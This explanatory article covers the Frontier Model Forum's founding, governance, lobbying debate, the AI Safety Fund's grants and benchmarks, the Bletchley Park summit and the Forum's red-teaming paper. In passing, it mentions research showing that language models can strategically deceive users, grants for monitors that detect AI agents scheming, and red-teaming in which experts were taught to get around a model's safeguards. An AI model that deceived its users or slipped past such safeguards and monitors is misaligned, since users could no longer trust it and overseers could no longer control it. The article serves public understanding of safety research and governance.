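# The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Safety Fund at the International AI Summits

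## The AI summits and the founding of the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an American non-profit industry body that works on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In October 2023 the Forum announced the AI Safety Fund, which pays independent researchers to study the risks of frontier models. A few days later, governments and AI companies met in England for the first of the AI summits, a series of intergovernmental meetings later held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

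Throughout this period, the Forum's members also dealt with governments individually by meeting ministers, signing pledges and letting state institutes test their models. A summit result that suits the members is therefore weak evidence that the Forum caused it. This is the main reason the Forum is hard to judge.

### The four summits

Britain hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second, the AI Seoul Summit, in Seoul and online on 21 and 22 May 2024. France hosted the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

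These meetings produced declarations signed by governments and pledges signed by companies about their own conduct. The declarations, beginning with the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, set out a shared view of AI and what the governments meant to do about it together. They are not treaties, and companies do not sign them. The best-known pledges are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which 16 companies made on 21 May 2024. Each company promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework, a policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. An industry body fits awkwardly into this arrangement because it is not a state and, since it trains no models, has no testing or release decisions of its own to make promises about.

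### The launch of July 2023

The immediate background to the Forum was a set of voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration on 21 July 2023. The companies were the Forum's four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’*, they agreed to test their systems before release, in-house and with outsiders, to share information about managing risks, and to invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Observers noted at the time that AI firms already did many of these things. Another commitment was to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards and practices. When the four founders announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July, they were also fulfilling this commitment.

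The joint announcement, which Anthropic (2023) and its partners published that day, contained four objectives:

1. to advance safety research, and to make possible independent and standardised evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves);
2. to identify best practices for developing and deploying frontier models, and to help the public understand the technology;
3. to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies;
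4. to support uses of AI against large social problems, with climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats as examples.

The Frontier Model Forum no longer lists the fourth objective. Its *Our mission* page gives three mandates, which correspond roughly to the first three objectives: best practices and standards, the science of safety and security, and information sharing. The Forum now concentrates on severe risks to public safety, especially from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks.

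The founders' plan for the first year covered three areas of work and did not limit what the four companies could build or release. First, they would exchange best practices across industry, government and academia. Second, they would coordinate research on technical problems including adversarial robustness (whether a model holds up against people who try to trick it), mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can no longer check directly). One early result of this research would be a public library of tests and benchmarks. Third, they would set up secure ways for companies and governments to tell one another about risks, borrowing from responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where the person who finds a flaw reports it privately so that the owner can fix it before it becomes public.

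The founders defined frontier models as large, versatile machine-learning models with abilities beyond those "currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excludes every existing model, yet only organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models could join the Forum. Presumably the founders meant the next generation of models, which they were about to build.

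The Forum has since adopted a definition that a company can meet. For membership, a frontier model is now a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. A model released in June 2026, for instance, had to beat only models already widely deployed by June 2025. The Forum describes the definition as intentionally broader than the current state of the art, and a developer some months behind the leaders can still meet it.

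The remaining membership conditions in 2023 were a strong commitment to safety and a willingness to contribute to joint work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page now describes these conditions in more detail. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It must support third-party evaluations and independent studies. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years.

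These are all conditions of entry. The page describes no procedure for inspecting members after they join or for expelling those that no longer meet the conditions. In this respect, the Forum differs from a self-regulatory organisation such as FINRA, through which American securities brokers set and enforce their own rules under a public regulator.

The founders took a cooperative tone towards governments. They credited the US and British governments, the European Union, the G7 and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies) with important contributions, and called the Forum "one vehicle" for discussion across organisations. They promised to consult governments and civil society on the Forum's design within weeks. They also offered to "help support and feed into" three multilateral efforts: the G7's Hiroshima process, in which the seven governments were working out common principles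 for advanced AI; the Trade and Technology Council, a standing body in which the United States and the EU discussed economic policy; and the OECD's work on the dangers of AI, its effects on society and possible standards for it. They did not mention the AI safety summit that Britain had announced in June for later that year, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the companies created the Forum for the summits.

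### Legal form, money and control

The Forum is exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues, chambers of commerce and trade associations. These organizations promote the common interests of a line of business. They may lobby far more freely than charities under section 501(c)(3), which risk their tax status if they lobby too much. The Forum's promise on its governance page not to engage in lobbying is therefore its own policy rather than a legal requirement.

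The Forum's income comes from its members' fees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Over the two years, programmes took 55 to 61 per cent of annual spending and administration took 35 to 42 per cent. If the six members shared the 2025 sum equally, each would pay $500,000, which is very little for companies of this size. The British government gave its AI taskforce, the forerunner of its AI safety institute, £100 million in 2023. On $3 million a year, an organisation can employ a small staff, hold workshops and publish papers, which is more or less what the Forum does. It brings together specialists from its members and from outside and turns their discussions into issue briefs and technical reports. Its four streams of work are biology, cyber capabilities, the security of the AI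 systems themselves, and safety frameworks.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, joined in October 2023 from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. An operating board with one representative from each member oversees the Forum. Anthropic's representative is Michael Sellitto, its head of global affairs, and Google DeepMind's is Owen Larter, who heads frontier policy and public affairs. Meta's is Polina Zvyagina, a director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's is Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy. Microsoft's is Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is Nicole Foster, a director at Amazon Web Services. At least four of the six work in policy or public affairs, and none has a research title. This is a little surprising for a body whose stated business is safety science, but less so given that the Forum exists partly to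 talk to governments. So some of the people who oversee it probably also speak to governments for their own companies.

The founders also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide strategy and priorities, and they expected to set it up "over the coming months". In May 2024, ten months after the launch, the promise on the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* page still had the same wording. Neither the later annual report nor the current account of the Forum's governance mentions an advisory board, and the operating board is the only overseeing body either describes. The Forum most likely never formed the advisory board. Outsiders attend its workshops and may well influence its papers, but as far as the published documents show, everyone with formal authority over the Forum works for a member company or the Forum itself.

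Meta's absence at the launch was conspicuous because it had made its model Llama 2 freely available that same month, and the founders were known to be uneasy about open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that he was "very concerned about where it's going". OpenAI's spokeswoman Kayla Wood said this was only an initial launch and that other companies were welcome. The Frontier Model Forum later announced that Meta and Amazon were both joining, which brought the membership to six, where it has stayed.

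All six members are American companies. Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the whole Chinese industry, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are outside the Forum. The 12-month rule is generous enough that capability alone would probably not keep all of them out. Some may find the conditions on published safety guidelines and review processes harder to meet, and others may not want to join. The Forum can therefore speak at most for the largest American developers, which limits what it can offer a government at a summit that Chinese and European companies also attend.

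### Whether the Forum is a lobby

On the day of the launch, an OpenAI spokesperson said the Forum would not lobby, Reuters reported in *AI industry leaders create forum to build powerful tech safely* (Mehta and Dastin, 2023). The same afternoon, *Fortune* published *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...* (Confino, 2023), whose full headline called the Forum perhaps "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum has kept to its position, writing in an August 2024 progress update that its goal "is to inform and educate, not to lobby."

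The Forum was only a few hours old, so Confino could not judge it by its conduct. He based his case on what trade associations usually do and on the views of Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying. Fagan thought any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. In his view, people who visit a policymaker's office are there to put forward a position for their supporters, and a company's supporters are its shareholders. He still thought lawmakers would have to use what the Forum offered, if cautiously, because companies know how their models work and what data went into them, and regulators "will always be behind" in this knowledge. Regulators keep the power to make the rules, and Fagan thought they also bear the burden of preventing undue influence.

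Much of the disagreement is thus about the meaning of one word, and a later case shows why that meaning matters. On 4 June 2026 the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on AI and cybersecurity. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) said he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and would inform the debate instead. Much of his testimony did provide information, such as how the cyber capabilities of new models compared with earlier forecasts.

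He also recommended that policymakers strengthen the existing channels through which AI companies share information, rather than create entirely new ones. He said the government should give clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. He also argued that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would fail without action against adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one in breach of the owner's terms.

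There are respectable arguments for each of these points, but each also suits the Forum's members. The existing channels include the Forum's own, the antitrust guidance would protect members when they share information through it, and three of them (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) had publicly complained about distillation earlier in the year. American disclosure law does not treat testimony before a congressional committee as a lobbying contact, so Meserole kept his word in the legal sense, although he was lobbying in Fagan's sense. The description "to inform and educate" is accurate for most of the Forum's published work, but it is too modest for testimony like this.

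When the Forum launched, Tech Monitor observed that it was unclear whether the promise not to lobby also applied to the member companies. It did not, and all of them have continued to lobby in their own names. A member therefore loses little from the Forum's promise, since its own staff can ask for whatever the Forum will not. It may even benefit, because officials are likely to be more receptive to a technical body that does not lobby them.

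### The charge of pre-empting regulation

The most serious criticism at the launch was about timing and purpose. KTVZ's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announce industry group to promote safe AI* noted that the four companies had announced their own body just before lawmakers in the United States and the European Union were due to push for binding rules that autumn. In the Financial Times' *Major AI companies form group to research, keep control of AI* (2023), Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, called the companies' reassurances "an attempt to avoid regulation; to assert the ability to self-regulate". She was very sceptical that they could regulate themselves and said rules had to come from a government that represents the people.

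Zakrzewski and Tiku, in *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up*, pointed to two precedents for the Frontier Model Forum. Social media companies share information about terrorist threats through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, and Meta set up and funded the Oversight Board to rule on hard questions about content. Consumer advocates had criticised such bodies for outsourcing accountability and distracting policymakers from legislation. The day before the Frontier Model Forum's launch, Senator Josh Hawley had told a hearing that the companies now building AI were the same ones that had evaded oversight of social media.

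Bender also objected that fear of machines that would "come alive and take over" distracted attention from data theft, surveillance and the spread of insecure work. The Forum's definition of a frontier model gave her some support. A body concerned with models more powerful than any in existence would have little to do with copyright, data protection and privacy, which regulators were then examining. The US Federal Trade Commission had just opened an investigation of OpenAI over privacy and consumer harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had taken a position similar to the Forum's on a world tour that spring. "We're not advocating for regulation of the current models," he told an audience in Jordan, though he conceded that a model with the power of all human civilisation would deserve some regulation.

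The founders hardly gave an answer, so it has to be pieced together. When Confino asked for comment, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft referred him to the press release, and Anthropic did not reply. In the release, the four founders agreed with governments that the technology needed "appropriate guardrails", and OpenAI's Anna Makanju called for "oversight and governance". Besides the assurance about lobbying, the founders said the Forum would support public initiatives, promised to consult on its design, and left membership open to others.

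None of this fully answers the objection from Bender and the consumer advocates, because a respectable private body can make public rules look less urgent simply by existing, even if it never opposes a particular bill or speaks to a legislator. Some outside control over the Forum would have helped, and the advisory board was the only part of the plan that came close to providing it. In ITPro's *Big Tech AI alliance has ‘almost zero’ chance of achieving goals*, Kate Devlin of King's College London welcomed the Forum in principle but warned that a critical examination of the technology's effects had to be free of conflicts of interest. The Forum's formal structure does not address her warning.

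However, the charge was a poor prediction for at least the EU, where the Forum did not prevent binding rules. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places legal duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The claim about subject matter is harder to test. Within weeks of the launch, the word "frontier" was prominent in the British government's plans for Bletchley Park, but governments had their own advisers and worries, and a shared vocabulary does not show who persuaded whom.

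Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made the opposite criticism. She put the chance that "a group of diehard competitors" would agree on a useful common solution, and get it implemented everywhere, at practically zero. If she was right, the Forum was too weak to achieve much, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the companies used it to hold off regulation. The Forum's modest budget and lack of any means of enforcement support her view, at least for the early years.

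### Four questions for each summit

The Forum's own contribution at a given summit, as distinct from its members' individual contributions, depends on the answers to four questions.

Whether the Forum was present is the easiest question to answer and the least informative. The Forum reports that it took part in the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits "along with each of our member firms". Because every member also attended, the Forum's presence is weak evidence of its influence. Its absence from a meeting where the important decisions were made would be more informative.

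Whether a government used an individual or a collective channel depends on whom it asked to act or sign. If it writes to companies by name and each one answers, the channel is individual, even if all the companies belong to the Forum. If it asks the Forum for a common position or a piece of work, the channel is collective. The form of the request also shows whom the government thought able to deliver.

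Identifying whose proposals appear in the final text requires comparing it with what the Forum and individual companies had published beforehand, paying close attention to the dates. An idea that one company had already put into its own policy is that company's, even if the Forum later circulated it more widely. The Forum deserves credit where it settled something that its members had not settled separately.

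Comparing the Forum's members with developers outside it gives a rough idea of whether the summits' results would have differed without the Forum. If xAI or Mistral signs the same pledge as the members, membership was not necessary for signing it. The Forum might still have affected how well the signatories later kept the pledge, and the same comparison can help show this too. But the Forum admits only companies that already have safety guidelines and review processes, so a member that does better than an outsider may have been doing better before it joined.

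## The AI Safety Fund

Most of the Forum's work consists of workshops and papers, and it is hard to tell how much of it the member companies would have done anyway. The AI Safety Fund is easier to judge because the Forum's four founders paid into it together, outside researchers spent the money, and other people now use some of the results.

### The announcement of 25 October 2023

The founders announced the Fund a week before the Bletchley Park summit, along with Meserole's appointment and a paper on red teaming (probing an AI system for harmful capabilities and weaknesses). According to the joint text in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the companies and their philanthropic partners were committing more than $10 million. The partners were two American foundations, McGovern and Packard, and two wealthy individuals, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. Schmidt, a former chief executive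 of Google, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, both had ties to companies whose models the Fund would study.

The founders argued that industry had advanced AI capabilities quickly over the previous year and that new academic research on safety was now needed. The Fund would support independent researchers at universities, research institutions and start-ups around the world. Its main purpose was to pay for new evaluations and red-teaming techniques, especially for potentially dangerous capabilities.

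The founders' White House commitments of July 2023 included a pledge to make it easier for third parties to discover and report vulnerabilities in their systems, and the founders called the Fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment". The connection is rather loose, because the Fund offered only money, and outsiders who look for flaws in a model also need access to it and some assurance that the company will not suspend their accounts or sue them. The Frontier Model Forum's April 2024 notice, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, also restricted grants to research on deployed versions of models, so a grant could not pay for pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its release.

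At the launch, the Packard Foundation intended to contribute but had not formally committed any money, according to a footnote in OpenAI's version of the announcement. The founders had no call for proposals ready and promised one "within the next few months". They also expected other partners to contribute. The Forum's own copy, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, omits both that sentence and the footnote. The Forum's later lists of supporters contain the same eight names, except that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has replaced Schmidt himself. The lists do not include any government or the Forum's two later members, Amazon and Meta.

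### How Meridian ran the Fund

The founders chose the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit that specialised in bringing together parties with different interests, to administer the Fund. Meridian did this work under the name Meridian Prime. An advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies, and people with grantmaking experience would support it.

The Fund approached the first-round recipients, whom the April 2024 notice describes as "solicited grantees", and Meridian did not hold an open competition. Soliciting grantees lets a new fund quickly reach groups that already do good work, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses them, and the notice does not identify who chose this round's recipients.

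The open calls came at the end of 2024. Meridian published the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), or request for proposals, on cybersecurity and a parallel *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity on 18 November, with a deadline of 20 January 2025. A third *RFP* (2024), on AI agents and synthetic media, followed on 16 December and closed on 31 January. The calls covered a wide range of work:

- The cybersecurity call asked for tests of whether models can find new vulnerabilities or automate long attacks. It also asked for uplift studies, which compare people working alone with people who have help from an AI system.
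- The biosecurity call covered similar studies, such as whether a model can help someone to hide the making of a weapon. It also covered safeguards, including ways to remove hazardous knowledge from a model and to make openly released models harder to tamper with.
- The third call covered ways to identify and supervise AI agents, and tests of how well watermarks and similar labels on AI-generated media resist removal.

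University laboratories, non-profits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission could apply. The first two calls offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for a planned total of 8 to 10 projects, while the third capped grants at $500,000. Projects could last up to a year. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy and confirm in advance that they could sign the grant agreement. Evaluators judged proposals on eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance to frontier models, plans for peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity, and how openly the researchers would share their results.

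The calls do not name the evaluators or state who made the final decision. A leftover footer in two of them refers to draft terms of reference for a technical review, dated May 2024, so Meridian probably had some sort of expert panel. It is unclear whether the panel made the decisions or only advised.

Meridian's role mattered because a company that chooses its own examiners can leave out the harshest ones. Meridian had less reason to do this because it had no models to sell. All three calls stated that the Fund was independent of its funders and that criticizing them would not disqualify applicants. But the separation was never complete. Company experts had places on the planned advisory committee, and Meridian (2023) announced at the launch that it would partner with the Forum and draw on its member companies' expertise. Meridian would also have needed the funders' goodwill if it wanted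 them to refill the Fund.

### The Forum takes over

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The AI Safety Fund had been holding proposals since January and had not yet announced any results. In a notice on its website, the Fund told applicants that the Forum would take over its management and announce the outcome of the competition. According to the notice, the Forum was chosen for its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to align research spending with new priorities in AI safety.

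These arguments are reasonable if the aim is useful research. The developers know which questions they cannot answer, and a manager who talks to them every week can direct money to those questions. However, the founders had appointed an outside administrator to keep some distance between the developers and the grants. In an earlier version of its *AI Safety Fund* page, the Frontier Model Forum described the Fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". On the current page, the Forum says it manages the Fund directly, and it uses the word "independent" only for the research.

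Researchers applied in January to a fund that was independent of its funders, but they received their answer from an industry body. Four of the six people on that body's operating board represent companies that paid into the Fund. Reporting the launch for Information Age in 2023, Hurst wrote that Meserole would oversee the Fund. This did not match the founders' plan at the time, but it has been broadly true since mid-2025.

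It is unclear how much of the selection Meridian had finished before the transfer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* credits "a rigorous review process" but does not identify the reviewers. There is no sign that the process favoured friendly applicants. One grantee, Apollo Research, had become known for demonstrating that language models can strategically deceive their users, a finding that reflects poorly on the companies that build them. Still, applicants now have to rely on the Forum's good conduct, whereas before 2025 they also had an administrator outside the industry.

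### The two rounds of grants

The first round, which began in April 2024, provided $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. According to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, these grants covered evaluations of biological risk, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Under the April 2024 notice, the Fund was to publish the recipients' names that July. The annual report describes the work of only two grantees, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights. Both projects are almost certainly from this round, since they were well advanced before the Forum made any second-round awards.

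The second round drew more than 100 proposals. In November 2025 the Forum awarded just over $5.2 million to 11 of them, an average of about $475,000 each. It published the recipients' names on 11 December, but not the size of each grant.

| Recipient | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents from the outside |
| California Institute of Technology | Detection of proteins that mimic known biological threats |
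| Institute for Decentralized AI (Cosmos Institute) | Oversight of networks of many AI agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biological risks |
| FAR.AI | The gap between models' safeguards and their attackers |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for experiments designed by AI |
| Morgan State University | Cybersecurity work by people with and without AI tools |
| Nemesys Insights | An "ICS" benchmark (probably industrial control systems) and a human uplift study |
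| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate a computer |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents |

Four of the 11 recipients are universities, and the others are non-profits and companies. All appear to be based in North America or Britain, a narrower selection than the founders' phrase "from around the world" suggested. The Forum lists synthetic content among the subjects of the round, but none of the 11 titles mentions it. Either no proposal on watermarks and labels was good enough, or one of the projects covers the subject under another name.

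The second round was also slow. About ten months passed between the first deadline and the awards, and developers released several generations of models in that time. Each project may last up to a year, so many results will probably arrive around the end of 2026, three years after the launch.

The Forum does not give the Fund's remaining balance, and its figures imply different amounts. The annual report describes the Fund as a $12 million initiative, and the two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, which would leave at most $2.8 million. But in the same report Meserole writes that the Fund has allocated more than $10 million, which would leave less than $2 million. Meridian's fees or smaller grants outside the two rounds might explain the difference. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", and in August 2026 its page on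 the Fund still showed only two rounds.

### What the grants produced

The Fund's best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed it to find out whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. The test has 322 questions, many with original micrographs or photographs, about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. People usually learn this by doing laboratory work, so a model that can answer such questions could remove one obstacle for an inexperienced attacker.

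Götting and colleagues published the test in April 2025. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a later SecureBio paper, notes that models outperformed human experts on it. SecureBio makes the questions available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academics, and developers still use them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, assesses a new model on the part of the test that does not need images. Human experts answered 21.1 per cent of those questions correctly.

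The Beam report also points out that the test measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not whether someone could carry out an attack from start to finish. A model may answer better than a virologist and be of little use to a person who cannot handle a pipette. The test can still show that a model has reached the point where developers should investigate further, which is roughly how companies use such benchmarks.

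The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework from Nemesys Insights contains about 1,000 prompts. It follows the steps an attacker would have to complete, so that developers can see where a model would help most. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues described the design in a first paper in 2025, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites alongside the virology test. At the time of the Forum's annual report, the prompts were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would help attackers.

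*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI systems for biological research, calls the Nemesys framework an important step towards realistic threat scenarios, but criticises it for looking mainly at single tasks and lacking an explicit scale of how serious a model's help is. For its own comparison, the study used WMDP, an older public benchmark that it considered the most standard. The Nemesys framework's withheld prompts may be one reason it has not yet become the standard. Caution about publishing this material is right, but it makes the test harder for other researchers to adopt.

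Nemesys has also tested a model for Amazon, one of the Forum's members. For *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), it gave the model 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts scored the answers without seeing one another's marks or other identifying details. Nova Premier refused 17 per cent of the prompts and partly deflected another 18 per cent. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely not have answered. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was necessary, but not sufficient, to cross the threshold for biological threats in Amazon's safety framework. The study was exploratory and the Fund may not have paid for any of it, but it shows that a grantee reported an unfavourable finding about a member's model and that the member published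 it.

### The size of the Fund

The AI Safety Fund's two rounds of grants cost almost twice the $5 million that the Forum received for its own work in 2024 and 2025 combined.

It was also comparable in size to one of the British government's programmes. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Britain announced grants for research on systemic safety, meaning the resilience of infrastructure and social systems to AI. The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. The total was therefore at most £4 million, or a little over $5 million, about the same as the Fund's second round. The Fund made fewer, larger grants, mostly for work on the models themselves.

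A later British programme, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, was much bigger. It has £27 million from several governments, companies and charities for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. OpenAI alone contributed £5.6 million (roughly $7.5 million), about four fifths of what the Fund granted in its two rounds. Britain announced the money on 20 February 2026, as the New Delhi summit ended, in a statement reproduced by Granted AI. Microsoft also supported the project, so two of the Forum's founders each gave new research money to a government programme in their own names while the fund they had set up together was running low.

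Members can also fund outside research in other ways. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists the Amazon Research Awards and the company's research centres at universities among its contributions to the field. Amazon can choose the subjects and researchers for these programmes itself.

The Fund was tiny compared with what its founders spent on building AI. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to a further investment in OpenAI, which the press reported as $10 billion over several years. The Fund's original $10 million is a thousandth of that amount. Even if the four companies had split the full $12 million equally, each would have contributed only $3 million.

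The companies probably paid less than the announced figure, since philanthropists gave some of the money, but the Forum has not disclosed how much each group gave. The 2023 announcement gives only a combined total, and neither the annual report nor the Forum's pages on the Fund divide it between companies and philanthropists. It is quite possible that the philanthropists gave half or more. The split matters for judging the companies' generosity, and the Forum could easily publish it.

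### Did the Fund build up independent evaluation?

The Fund paid for some good tests. It made 23 grants in a field that had few sources of money in 2023, and the Virology Capabilities Test became a common reference for developers. But several of the grantees, such as SecureBio, were already established and had other supporters. SecureBio's later benchmark, ABC-Bench, tests whether AI agents can carry out laboratory-related tasks such as designing DNA fragments or programming a robot. The ABC-Bench paper thanks Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn, along with other organisations that it does not name. Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting results on these tasks in 2025, before the Forum made its second round of awards. SecureBio would quite likely have become an important evaluator without the Fund, though perhaps more slowly.

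Writing a test also does not give outsiders the power to run it. When a developer runs an outside benchmark on its own model, the developer chooses the settings and decides what to publish. Outsiders can run the same test on the public version, but the model may refuse the task. One ABC-Bench task is to disguise DNA sequences so that they get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt. Public models should refuse this task, but the refusals left the researchers unable to measure what those models could do if someone got around the safeguards.

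An evaluator usually needs a version of the model with fewer safeguards to find that out, and only the developer can provide one. The Fund's rule about deployed models did not address this problem. Its grants have given outsiders better tests, but no right to run them on these versions. Grants of a year or less also make it hard to sustain a permanent group of evaluators, which has to keep its staff between projects and revise its tests as models improve.

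### Was it a gesture for the summit?

The timing of the launch looks deliberate. Hurst, in *$10m AI Safety Fund launched by GenAI consortium*, placed it in the run-up to the British summit the following week. The founders did not mention the summit in their announcement, and they had another reason to go public that day, which was to introduce the Forum's first director. But the Fund's readiness does not explain the date, since they announced a total before one of the donors had formally committed its share, and the first open calls did not appear until almost 13 months later.

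The Fund was also cheap, at least for the companies, but it was more than a gesture. It has granted most of the money its founders promised, and the virology test alone would be a respectable return on $4 million.

There is little evidence that the Fund impressed the governments at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention it. Britain later set up its own research programmes, and when OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to support one, they dealt directly with the government.

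## Bletchley Park, November 2023: the Forum beside its members

The Bletchley Park summit was small. Matt Clifford, who helped to plan it for the British government, expected about 100 people, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the Forum among 40 companies and related organisations. It has separate entries for Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and for Amazon Web Services and Meta, which had not yet joined the Forum. None of these companies therefore depended on the Forum for a place at the summit.

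### The Forum's part in the proceedings

The first day consisted mainly of eight roundtables, four on the risks of frontier AI and four on what developers, governments, the international community and scientists should do about them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries. Ministers from Canada, Singapore and Britain chaired three roundtables, Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired one, and people from research and non-profit organisations chaired the other four. None of the chairs came from the Forum or an AI company.

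One of the eight chairs was Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded in 2016 by several large technology companies, whose members also include academics and campaign groups. The British government was evidently willing to give a chair to a body with industry roots, but it chose one that was older and much broader than the Forum. The Forum's founders had introduced its first director only a week before the summit.

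The chairs did not attribute remarks to individual participants, so the Forum may have contributed to the discussions. For the second day, the UK government planned a smaller meeting of selected governments, companies and experts, convened by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. This meeting produced the summit's main agreement involving companies, an arrangement for testing new models. The published statement lists the companies by name but does not include the Forum, although the Forum was on the general list.

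The organisers had designed the summit around individual companies from the start. According to the UK government, the summit's third objective was to discuss measures that "individual organisations should take to increase frontier AI safety". The companies also had access to Sunak before the Forum existed. Perrigo (2025) recounts in *Ground zero for AI safety* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic went to Downing Street in May 2023 to talk to him about AI.

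The Forum had some informal contact with the people around the summit. Shortly before it began, a writer for the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge, met Chris Meserole at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, where Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, was giving a speech. The writer called Meserole's new organisation the "Foundation Model Forum", so the name was not yet well known. There is no public evidence of what came of their conversation.

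### The paper on red teaming

The Forum's main technical contribution before the summit was its paper on red teaming, published on 25 October. The founders wanted to give researchers, governments and other companies a common starting point for discussing AI safety, and presented the paper as a first step. *What is Red Teaming?* (Frontier Model Forum, 2023) defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The term comes from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates an attacker. The Forum's version covers the whole system, including its data and the software around the model, as well as the model's answers.

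Most of the paper consists of four case studies, one from each founder:

- **Microsoft** tested GPT-4 and the chatbot it built on it, Bing Chat. More than 20 of its experts first explored the model without any of Microsoft's safeguards. More than 50 then tested the chatbot with safeguards in place, concentrating on different features and risks each week. The company concluded that developers have to test both the underlying model and each product.
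- **OpenAI** recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to test early versions of GPT-4. They specialised in subjects from chemistry and nuclear risks to law and education. OpenAI reduced many of the risks they found, but it acknowledged that some remained and that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation.
- **Google DeepMind** used one language model to write test questions for another, called Gopher, while a third model scored the answers. The process found about 500,000 opening questions that drew offensive replies.
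- **Anthropic** spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months in 2023. It taught them to get around its model's safeguards and gave them an interface without the usual monitoring. The model sometimes produced detailed knowledge at an expert's level, and Anthropic worried that future models could help attackers within two or three years.

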